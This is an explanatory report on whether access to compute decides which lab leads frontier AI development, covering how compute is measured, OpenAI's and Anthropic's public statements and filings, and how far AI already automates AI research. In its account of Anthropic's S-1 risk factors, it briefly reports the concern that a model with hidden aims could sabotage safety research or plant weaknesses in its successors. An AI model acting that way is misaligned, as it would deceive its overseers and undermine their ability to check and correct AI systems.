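# Does access to compute decide who leads frontier AI development?

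## What compute is, and what it would mean for it to decide the race

Compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that builds models at or near the highest capability available, which takes an enormous amount of compute. The largest frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (until recently xAI). Many people in and around these labs believe that AI systems will soon do most of the research that goes into building AI, and that whichever lab has the most compute when that happens will take a permanent lead. If they are right, the contest to lead AI development is mostly a contest for chips, buildings and electricity. But this belief combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

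### Chips, buildings and power

A model is a very large collection of numbers. Training and using it consist mainly of multiplying and adding those numbers, so a developer with more chips can do more of this arithmetic each second. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own, called TPUs and Trainium.

The chips have to exchange data quickly, so operators pack them close together in cabinets called racks. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from the research group Epoch AI, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws about a tenth of that. Fans cannot remove so much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to chillers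 or cooling towers outside. Electricity comes from the grid or from gas turbines on the site, with diesel generators in reserve. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, will use about as much power as Seattle, cost some $32 billion and take around two years to build. A lab that wants more compute next month therefore has to find it in existing data centres.

Labs seldom own those buildings. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, while Google DeepMind and Meta's lab receive a share of what their parent companies hold. In any comparison between labs, a lab's compute therefore means the capacity it can use, whether or not it owns it.

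### Counting it

The basic unit of compute is the operation, a single multiplication or addition. A training run is measured in total operations, and a chip's speed in operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained its model Grok 4 with about 500 trillion trillion operations, using the equivalent of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the H100's rated speed, that many chips would need 29 days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

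Chips differ in speed, so simply counting them is misleading. Computing power is instead measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides each chip's rated speed by the H100's, which it takes as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI training. Amazon's Trainium2 equals about 0.66 of an H100, and a chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 system equals about 2.53.

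Companies, however, usually announce their capacity in gigawatts. Converting this to computing power means accounting for the electricity that never reaches a GPU. Epoch AI estimates that servers draw 1.53 watts in total for every watt their GPUs draw at full load. Switches and other shared equipment raise the total by a factor of 1.14, which gives the site's "IT power". Cooling, lighting and electrical losses then multiply it by about 1.4. The product is 2.44, so only about 41 percent of a site's peak power goes to the GPUs.

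Take one gigawatt of IT power, all of it feeding GB200 systems. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database divides the IT power by the power that each chip needs once its share of the servers and shared equipment is included:

- Power per chip: 1,833 watts at the server × 1.14 = about 2,090 watts.
- Number of chips: 1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 2,090 watts = about 478,000, or some 6,600 racks.
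- Computing power: 478,000 × 2.53 = about 1.21 million H100-equivalents.

The same gigawatt would power about 688,000 H100s, at 1,275 watts each at the server. The age of a lab's chips can thus matter nearly as much as the size of its electricity supply. What the "gigawatt" figure covers can matter nearly as much too. If it covers the whole facility, including cooling, dividing by 1.4 leaves 714 megawatts for the equipment, and the GB200 total drops to about 865,000. Epoch AI faced this ambiguity when it converted the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025 into about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. It assigned a 90% probability that OpenAI meant power for the computing equipment alone, and gave a likely range of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents.

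An H100-equivalent also measures only theoretical speed. It doesn't account for memory, the connections between chips, or idle time. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres draw on average only 60 to 80 percent of the power they could. Two labs with equal totals may therefore get rather different amounts of work out of their chips.

### What a lab does with it

The best-known use of compute is the training run, in which tens of thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting one model's parameters to improve its answers. At the end, the lab has a model it can release. Compute used this way is called training compute.

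Before committing so much to a single run, a lab wants to know that its ideas work. Researchers therefore use experimental compute to test a new network design or a different mixture of data in other runs, most of them smaller, whose models the public never sees.

A finished model also needs chips every time someone uses it. This inference compute has two purposes. Some of it serves paying customers. The rest runs the lab's own AI agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps by writing code, running it and reacting to the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Such agents need compute for their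 experiments as well as for their own reasoning.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) treats training, experimental and inference compute as separate inputs, since a shortage of any one could hold up research even when the others are plentiful. These uses are harder to separate in a lab's own records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that labs disclose how they use their chips, needs extra categories for classifiers that detect misuse and for idle chips. It also separates out customer traffic that a lab later trains on, which both earns revenue and improves the next model.

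For the most part, the same chips can do all of this work, so a lab can usually move them between serving customers and research. But cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, and Epoch AI points out that the developer may be unable to move the chips used for those services to research.

### Self-improvement, automation, acceleration, explosion

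Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that some people apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history. Anthropic reserves it for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". By that definition, a lab where agents do nine tenths of the work and humans choose the direction would not yet qualify.

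Full automation of research means that AI does all of the work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from automatability, the point at which AI could match human researchers at equal cost. A lab might pass that point and still keep its staff, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even when human labour and compute stop growing. An intelligence explosion is more extreme. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed every human intellectually could design better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, reprints the passage. Forethought uses the term for any feedback loop that makes AI progress very fast. Cunningham and colleagues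 use it in a strict mathematical sense, for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time.

AI research can be fully automated without producing self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose a lab's algorithmic efficiency (how little training compute it needs to reach a given level of capability) doubles once a year while humans do the research. AI then takes over completely, and the next doubling takes three months, which is four times as fast. But the easiest ideas may be found first, so that the following doublings take four months, then five, then six.

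Suppose instead that the first doubling takes three months, the next takes three halves of a month, then three thirds, three quarters and so on. Progress keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite on any date, because the sum of the intervals grows without limit. If the intervals shrink faster, with each half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into six months. That would be an explosion in the strict sense, though physical limits would cut it short.

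Good concluded that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would follow. Cunningham and colleagues object that diminishing returns or a shortage of some input could prevent it, so whether the feedback loop is strong enough has to be measured. Forethought distinguishes three loops: AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots manufacture more chips. The software loop has the shortest delay, since training a new model takes about three months, whereas building a chip factory takes years. The belief about compute mostly concerns the software loop, because a single lab could run it on chips it already has.

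### Three strengths of the claim

In this report, the leading lab is the one with the most capable model, whether or not the public can use it, and regardless of revenue or fame. One common measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. The gap between two labs is often easiest to understand as the number of months between the leader reaching a given score and the follower reaching it.

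The mildest claim is that compute helps: if a lab gets more chips and nothing else changes, its models will improve faster. Evidence against this would be labs that gained a lot of compute but improved their models no faster, or research that went no faster when researchers could run more experiments. A poorly run lab that wasted its chips would not refute the claim, because the comparison is with the same lab using fewer chips.

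A stronger claim is that compute is necessary to stay at the frontier, so a lab with less than some share of the leaders' compute will fall behind, however good its people are. A developer that stayed within a few months of the leaders over several models, with a small fraction of their compute, would be strong evidence against this claim. One good release would not be enough. It would also matter how the developer kept up. If it relied on distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, it would still have depended on someone else's compute.

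Even if compute is necessary to lead, other factors may decide which lab does. Four labs might all have enough compute to compete, and their order might then depend on ideas, data or management. The strongest claim is that once AI does the research, compute alone determines who leads. A lab that overtook a rival with more compute after that point, and stayed ahead, would refute it. Until research is fully automated, the evidence can only be indirect, but the claim implies that labs' ranking should match their compute more and more closely as agents take over more of the work. If the two stay loosely related while automation advances, that counts against the claim.

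### What the strongest claim requires

First, nearly all AI research has to be automated. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecast that within a year or two the effective workforce of each frontier lab would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them machines. A workforce of that size does not guarantee fast research. If humans still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, the whole can never go more than ten times faster, a limit called Amdahl's law. Good human judgement may then be the scarce resource, and a lab cannot get more of it by adding chips.

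The speed of automated research then has to depend on compute and little else. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more compute speeds up research by allowing more AI researchers and experiments to run in parallel. Anthropic also expects compute to set the pace in a world of full self-improvement, but says the pace could instead depend on how quickly the systems discover more efficient methods. This is a large qualification, because a lab whose agents need half as much compute for the same work can run as many of them as a rival with twice the chips.

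For compute to decide the race, faster research must also produce a lead that lasts. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a framework for judging when an early lead in AI becomes economic dominance, distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from advantages that reinforce themselves. The same distinction applies to research, where a lab six months ahead may use its better models to widen the gap, or may run into harder problems first while the others catch up on problems it has already solved.

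Finally, rivals must be unable to copy the leader or catch up by spending more. Parrack, who writes about the United States and China, warns that distillation, stolen models or copied research secrets could wipe out a lead overnight. The leader can defend itself by keeping its best models for internal use and selling weaker ones. Even so, Whitfill, who co-wrote the Cunningham paper, finds it "non-obvious" that self-improvement would be a winning condition for the companies now in front.

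All four conditions have to hold. Someone who gave each a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all four together about a 24 percent chance. The conditions are also in some tension, because a lead in compute is safe only if chips are both decisive and very hard for anyone else to get. The more completely compute determines the speed of research, the more a wealthy latecomer can gain by buying it, and most of the chips belong to cloud companies whose business is renting them out.

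## Who says compute will decide the race, and how they argue it

The argument was circulating well before the labs put versions of it to investors. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay. He expected AI to match human AI researchers by about 2027, and thought a lab could then run many millions of automated researchers and compress perhaps ten years of algorithmic progress into one. He thought the most important objection was the shortage of compute for experiments, since a million times as many researchers sharing the same chips would not make progress a million times faster. He replied that automated researchers would use those chips far better than people do, for example by testing more ideas at small scale and making fewer mistakes that waste a run.

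Aschenbrenner thought securing a lead would take more than chips. He also wanted American labs to guard their algorithmic secrets, since China could save itself years of work by stealing them. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that if the United States kept advanced chips from China, only America and its allies might have the most powerful models for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", though he doubted whether anyone could know that the lead would last.

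The argument is weaker for companies than for countries, because a government can forbid chip exports but no American lab can stop another from renting chips. Both writers also had money at stake. Aschenbrenner went on to found an investment fund that bets on the AI boom, and export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

### OpenAI's memo to investors

In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", meaning that compute decides the contest. The newsletter writer taekim, who sides with OpenAI, published long extracts in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The memo's argument is mostly about products, despite the sweeping subject line. OpenAI compared its own capacity with its estimate of Anthropic's, predicted that the gap would widen, and wrote, "That gap matters because compute is now a product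 constraint."

A company short of chips has to ration its service, charge more or hold back new features, while one with chips to spare can offer its models to hundreds of millions of people and be generous to the developers who build on them. OpenAI presented itself as having chips to spare and accused companies without enough of making customers suffer for their poor planning. taekim added from experience that Anthropic's model Claude often went down because too many people wanted to use it.

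OpenAI also described a feedback loop, which Quartz summarised. Better hardware and stronger models lower the cost of each answer. The savings pay for a better product, which attracts more customers and brings in revenue to buy more hardware. Each cycle takes years because it depends on sales and construction. The loop does not require AI to do any research, so an investor could accept the argument and still expect human researchers to run the labs for decades.

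The loop had not worked very well for OpenAI up to then. Quartz reported that Anthropic's share of American businesses' AI spending had climbed to 40 percent while OpenAI's had fallen from 50 to 27 percent, even though OpenAI put its own computing capacity at the end of 2025 well above Anthropic's. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic was about to run out of computing capacity. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early April, and a company cannot triple its data centres in a few months. A lab with less compute can win customers and then struggle to serve them.

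OpenAI also cited the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had suggested that Anthropic may have given its Mythos model to only a handful of partner companies because it lacked the capacity for a general release. This is hard to confirm from outside the company. Anthropic later reported that Mythos had found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and a company might well restrict such a model even if it had enough chips to release it widely.

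The memo had an obvious commercial purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI planned to spend around $600 billion on chips and data centres by the end of the decade. Investors who doubted the value of scale would have questioned that plan, so OpenAI presented its largest expense as its main advantage.

A month later OpenAI's chief global affairs officer made a different case for compute in a letter to the leaders of Congress. Lehane (2026) called compute "the most critical resource for a nation to determine its own future" and asked the government to secure chips, power and technical staff in advance, much as it stores oil in the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. His example was Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research because it already had a suitable supercomputer. In his account, a government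 needs compute to use a model, which OpenAI would be selling, and he did not mention AI doing AI research.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted an "automated AI research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs by September 2026. The goal shows how much compute OpenAI means to give its agents, but not whether a rival with fewer GPUs would fall behind.

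### Anthropic's three futures

In *When AI builds itself*, which Fortune (2026) covered in early June 2026, Anthropic argues that AI advances mostly when researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart. Progress therefore depends mainly on how quickly a lab can run experiments and how many it can run at once. Once agents write the code and run the experiments, this work needs almost no human time but still needs compute.

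Anthropic supports the first half of this with its own records. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and over 90 percent by September, according to the company's later share-sale filing. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of making a small training program run as fast as possible. The best model made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

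It is less clear that agents can choose which experiments to run. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But at another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

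Anthropic then sketches three possible futures, and compute has a different role in each.

In the first, progress stalls. Research judgement may not improve with more data and compute, in which case the field would have to wait for a new idea. Or the world may run short of chips, electricity or grid connections, and compute would then limit the whole industry. Anthropic considers this future unlikely because every capability it can measure is still improving.

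In the second scenario, AI does most of the work of AI development while people choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this scenario. Under Amdahl's law, the work people still do would limit the speed of research, as it already does at Anthropic, where staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. A lab in this position might gain more from improving its review process than from renting more chips.

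In Anthropic's account, only the third scenario, full recursive self-improvement, would have progress "determined entirely by the availability of compute", or else by the discovery of more efficient methods. This is as close as the company comes to saying that compute decides the race, but the claim is about how fast AI would improve, not which company would lead. For compute to decide who leads, rivals would also have to be unable to copy the leader or outspend it.

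Anthropic discusses leadership when it considers a possible pause. It warns that whoever kept going while others stopped "could inherit the lead", and that a lab pausing alone would mostly change who was in front. So the company thinks a lab could lose today's lead by pausing for a while. This is a reason to keep racing, but it does not suggest that anyone's position is secure yet.

### "Closing the loop" in the prospectus

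The essay appeared within days of Anthropic's (2026) announcement on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. The full text, known as an S-1, came out in late October. Mowshowitz (2026) examined it closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published in his AI newsletter, and concluded that the core business plan was "closing the loop" and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. The June essay uses the same phrase for the stage at which agents can build and train models themselves.

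No other statement by a lab links self-improvement so directly with commercial survival. But the statement concerns automated research, which a lab with better agents and fewer chips could achieve first. The connection with compute comes mainly from the company's accounts. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, counted more than 580 uses of "compute" in the filing. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on compute for developing models in the first half of 2026, or roughly 60 cents for every dollar of its $16.29 billion in revenue.

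Anthropic also lists automated research among the risks to its business. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A model with hidden aims could sabotage that work or plant weaknesses in its successors. A lab that relies more on its agents to get ahead would also lose more if it had to stop and check them.

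Anthropic went further in passages it added to the filing on November 2, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The company admitted that its research had once sped up considerably without its noticing. Based on internal estimates for its next generation of models, it also expected that it might soon reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. The threshold is a dramatic acceleration of technical progress caused by AI. Anthropic had judged that no existing model crossed it, but it was still assessing the data.

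If a lab can miss a jump in the speed of its own research, outsiders are unlikely to know when this stage begins. Early claims to have reached it, or to be far from it, deserve some doubt.

In the same amendment, Anthropic said that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, even if that became technically possible. This is in tension with the June essay's third future. If people have to understand and approve each important step, the speed of development depends on them as well as on compute. A rival that involved fewer people in those decisions might then move faster with the same chips. Anthropic would be betting either that supervision can be made quick or that competitors will accept similar limits.

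凤凰网 notes the sceptics' reply that a prospectus is partly an advertisement, and that a company about to sell shares has every reason to hint at a spectacular breakthrough. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, the company offered about 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $59 billion at the middle of the range. Strong demand raised the final price to $83. But investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, and a company that warns of a danger is harder to sue when the danger arrives. That gives Anthropic a legal reason to mention self-improvement even if it thinks it fairly unlikely. The filing is good evidence that management takes self-improvement seriously, but poor evidence of how soon it will happen.

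Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argued that buying the shares makes sense only for someone who believes that Anthropic is about to win a race to superintelligence, and he compared this with waiting for the rapture. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. At that rate, the company's earlier valuation of $965 billion was about 14 times a year's revenue, and the roughly $1.75 trillion that the Associated Press reported after the first day of trading was about 26 times. The second figure is very high, but someone who expected sales to keep growing for several years could accept it without believing in superintelligence. Gruber's argument works better as a warning about motives, because the more Anthropic's share price depends on the expectation that it will win a race, the more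 the company gains when people believe that the race exists.

### Doing more with less

Only months earlier, Anthropic's leaders had been making a different argument. In January 2026 Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told CNBC that its approach was to do "more with less". She said Anthropic had always had a fraction of its competitors' compute and capital, but had still had the strongest models for most of the past few years. If so, good ideas and careful use of chips can make up for a considerable shortage of compute. She too had an interest in making her argument, because her company had fewer resources than its competitors at the time.

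Dario Amodei argued for restraint because a lab could commit to more computing capacity than its revenue could support, a concern compatible with thinking that compute is extremely valuable. In December 2025 he complained that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and in February 2026 he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players". taekim quotes both remarks. OpenAI argued in its April memo that Anthropic had underestimated demand.

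By then Anthropic was buying so much compute that "less" was a poor description. The same week, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, announced the company's largest compute deal so far, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, for about 3.5 gigawatts starting in 2027. Later it agreed to buy capacity from SpaceX, whose owner, Elon Musk, is also a competitor.

These purchases are consistent with Daniela Amodei's view. She said in the same interview that Anthropic would need more compute to stay at the frontier, so her position was that a lab can lead without having the most compute, though it still needs a great deal. Efficiency also makes each additional chip more useful, so a lab that gets twice as much research from a chip has more reason to rent another at the same price. The purchases are partly consistent with Dario Amodei's caution too, because a company whose revenue has tripled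 can safely commit to more than before. But his critics have the stronger argument on timing, because a lab that waits for the revenue before ordering data centres will run short if demand suddenly rises.

Rao said Anthropic was buying compute "to keep pace with this unprecedented growth". Quartz presented this remark as the company's answer to a memo that called it short of compute. He gave customer demand as the reason, as OpenAI had, and did not mention self-improvement.

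### When research might be automated

The date matters because new compute takes a long time to add. If AI takes over research in 2027, labs will be using capacity they have already ordered or can rent. If it happens in 2032, today's ranking of labs by compute is a much weaker guide to who will have the most.

In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI said that it had met its target of building an AI research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is weaker than a forecast, since companies set targets to motivate staff and impress investors. But by its own account OpenAI met the first target on time, which makes the second harder to dismiss.

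The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts earlier dates. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development substantially. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029. The authors also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

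They have less to gain financially than a lab does, although they are famous for a scenario set in 2027 and so have some stake in that date proving right. The more serious weakness is that their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. That may well be the right thing to look at, but their forecast changed a lot because of this one estimate, and correcting the estimate could reverse the change.

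The dates also refer to different events. OpenAI's automated researcher could do a competent scientist's job while the company's best people still choose the projects. The AI Futures Project means a system that could replace those people too. Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of progress, and a lab might cross it with many humans still doing research. Only the AI Futures Project's milestone comes close to the full automation that the strongest claim about compute requires, though it marks only when that automation becomes possible.

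### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 the leaders of several labs called for slowing frontier AI development. A lab can support a slowdown while still competing, because it may think that everyone would be safer if development were slower, but that it would lose its position to someone else if it slowed down alone.

In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier, including well-resourced labs in several countries, did the same and each could verify that the others had. It concedes that checking would be very hard, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and anyone who cheated could gain a great deal. The October filing took the same position. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it wants everything else to apply to the whole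 industry.

These calls are some evidence that lab leaders really expect research to accelerate. A company that saw AI as an ordinary product would have little reason to ask for a limit on how fast it could improve that product. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had given something up to make the request, but a conditional offer requires no sacrifice until others accept it. An agreement that slowed every lab equally would also protect the labs already in front.

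### Racing for customers or for self-improvement

*Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. The companies' own statements support this. OpenAI has given a date for automating research, and Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on doing so.

However, OpenAI in its memo and Anthropic in its reply mostly talked about customers when explaining why they need more chips. Anthropic's spending seems consistent with that explanation, or at least doesn't clearly contradict it. Its $9.7 billion of research compute went into models it sells as well as any attempt at self-improvement, and Garfinkle found that it spent over $3 billion on marketing in the same six months. A company that expected to win everything within a year or two by getting its agents to improve themselves would have less need for a sales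 force, except to pay for the chips.

That exception matters because revenue pays for a lab's next data centre. The two races also share a product, the coding agent, which business customers most want to buy and which a lab needs to automate its own research. When Anthropic took business customers from OpenAI, Quartz reported, OpenAI's executives called it a "wake-up call" and narrowed the company's focus to coding tools and business users. An outsider could see a lab that cares only about sales and one that cares only about self-improvement make the same decisions for several years.

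If chips ran short, a lab racing mainly toward self-improving AI would turn away paying customers to keep its own agents running, and might hold back its best model for internal use long after it was safe to sell. In April, OpenAI promised its investors enough capacity to serve everyone, and nothing it told them suggests that it planned to do either.

OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore claimed less in public than people around the labs often do. OpenAI says that compute limits what it can sell, and Anthropic says that compute could one day limit how fast AI improves. Neither has said publicly that the lab with the most chips will take a permanent lead. Their leaders may believe this privately, but they would have reasons not to say it, since doing so would alarm regulators and encourage every rival to buy more chips.

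## How a lab turns extra compute into faster research

A lab with more chips can speed up its research in two ways. It can run more AI agents at once, each doing part of a human researcher's job, or it can run more and larger experiments. Both methods give diminishing returns, so a lab that doubles its compute should not expect its models to improve twice as fast.

### More agents

An agent starts with access to the lab's code and a task, which a researcher has usually described in a few sentences. It uses inference compute while it works, and returns a program, a repaired training run or an analysis of results. With more chips, a lab can run more agents at once, or let each one work longer and try several solutions.

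Labs already use AI agents on a large scale. OpenAI reported in its September post that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that agents working interactively with the company's staff ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked.

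Agents can be good value on tasks that suit them. In Anthropic's project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a score of zero meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 percent and cost about $22 for each hour they worked. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic says the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size it sells.

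Few research problems have such a clear score. On the others, an agent often has to stop and ask a person. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, a newsletter piece based on the Wilmers study, reports that agents spend 80 percent of an interactive session waiting for a person to answer. People also have to read what the agents produce, and Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

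Adding more agents stops helping once the people who assign and check the work run out of time. A lab can delay this by giving agents bigger tasks and letting them ask fewer questions, but only if the agents are reliable enough to be left alone.

### More and larger experiments

Testing whether an idea improves a model takes code, a way to score the result, and compute. A lab with more chips can test more ideas at once, or test the same ideas on larger models. A technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers repeat promising tests at larger sizes, where each test uses much more compute.

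OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, its coding agent, but the company's compute also grew a great deal, so the figure can't separate the effect of the agents from that of the added compute.

A disruption at OpenAI gives an idea of how a lab uses spare compute. On August 7, the company found early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the workloads OpenAI examined. Researchers used about 85 percent of the freed chips for other models.

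So OpenAI had plenty of other experiments to run. But its researchers had presumably put their most valuable work first, and the replacements were experiments they had been willing to delay. Extra chips generally go to the next ideas on the list, which are usually a little less promising than the ones above them.

Agents run experiments too, so a lab that adds agents will soon want more chips for those experiments. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress and thinks it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. People disagree about whether clever agents could instead make do with fewer experiments.

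### Why 3.5 times the compute gives 1.9 times the speed

Research done in parallel partly duplicates itself. Ten agents looking for a faster way to train a model may find the same trick, or find two tricks that remove the same waste, so that using both saves no more than using one. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, and the simplest way to write it is:

research speed = (research input)^λ

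Both quantities are ratios that compare one lab with another or with itself at an earlier date. Doubling the input would double the speed if λ (lambda) were 1, while extra input would add nothing if λ were 0. Because of duplication, λ should lie between the two.

In his essay for Forethought on the United States and China, Parrack supposes that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that the American lab would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI systems were equally capable. The formula gives this result when λ is about 0.51 (log 1.9 ÷ log 3.5, or 0.642 ÷ 1.253), which means research speed would rise roughly with the square root of compute.

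In the summary of his argument, Parrack gives the reason for the smaller figure, that research "parallelizes imperfectly", but no exponent. The 0.51 is therefore what his two numbers imply in this formula, and he may have reached them by another route. The choice of λ makes a large difference:

| Compute compared with a rival | Speed if λ = 0.3 | Speed if λ = 0.51 | Speed if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
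| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 3.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 2.7 times |
| 10 times | 2.0 times | 3.2 times | 6.3 times |

With an exponent of 0.51, a lab needs almost four times its rival's compute to work twice as fast. Parrack concludes from this kind of arithmetic that the American lab could match its rival's research speed with under a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security.

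A different formula fits his example equally well. Suppose that compute can't speed up about a third of research time, and that the rest speeds up in proportion to compute. By Amdahl's law, 3.5 times the compute again gives 1.9 times the speed. But 100 times the compute would make this lab only 2.9 times as fast, and no amount would make it three times as fast. In the formula with λ, 100 times the compute would make it more than ten times as fast. The two formulas give similar results for today's differences in compute between labs but very different results for much larger ones, and a single pair of numbers isn't enough to tell which is right.

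Both versions also fit a lab where AI does nearly all the research. In such a lab, chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments, so 3.5 times the compute is 3.5 times the research input. Today people still do much of the work, and renting more chips does not add people. A lab's total research input therefore rises by less than its compute, and its research speeds up by less than the table suggests.

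### How much research AI already does

OpenAI updated its figures on November 18 in a second *Research acceleration* report. Without human intervention, agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

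For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier review the tasks that researchers gave to agents, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an unclear outcome. The November comparison used an updated method, so its figures are not exactly comparable with September's.

These rates depend heavily on which tasks researchers hand over. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of these two tasks, the average success rate would be 52 percent. If they then learned to delegate four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average would rise to 68 percent without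 any improvement in the agents. The average can also understate agents' improvement, because people tend to give better agents harder work. OpenAI cautions that a change in delegation may explain part of the increase.

OpenAI also valued its agents' work at the list prices an outside customer would pay. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build its computer systems. OpenAI's own costs may be quite different from these amounts, which would also rise if researchers switched to a more expensive model without getting more done.

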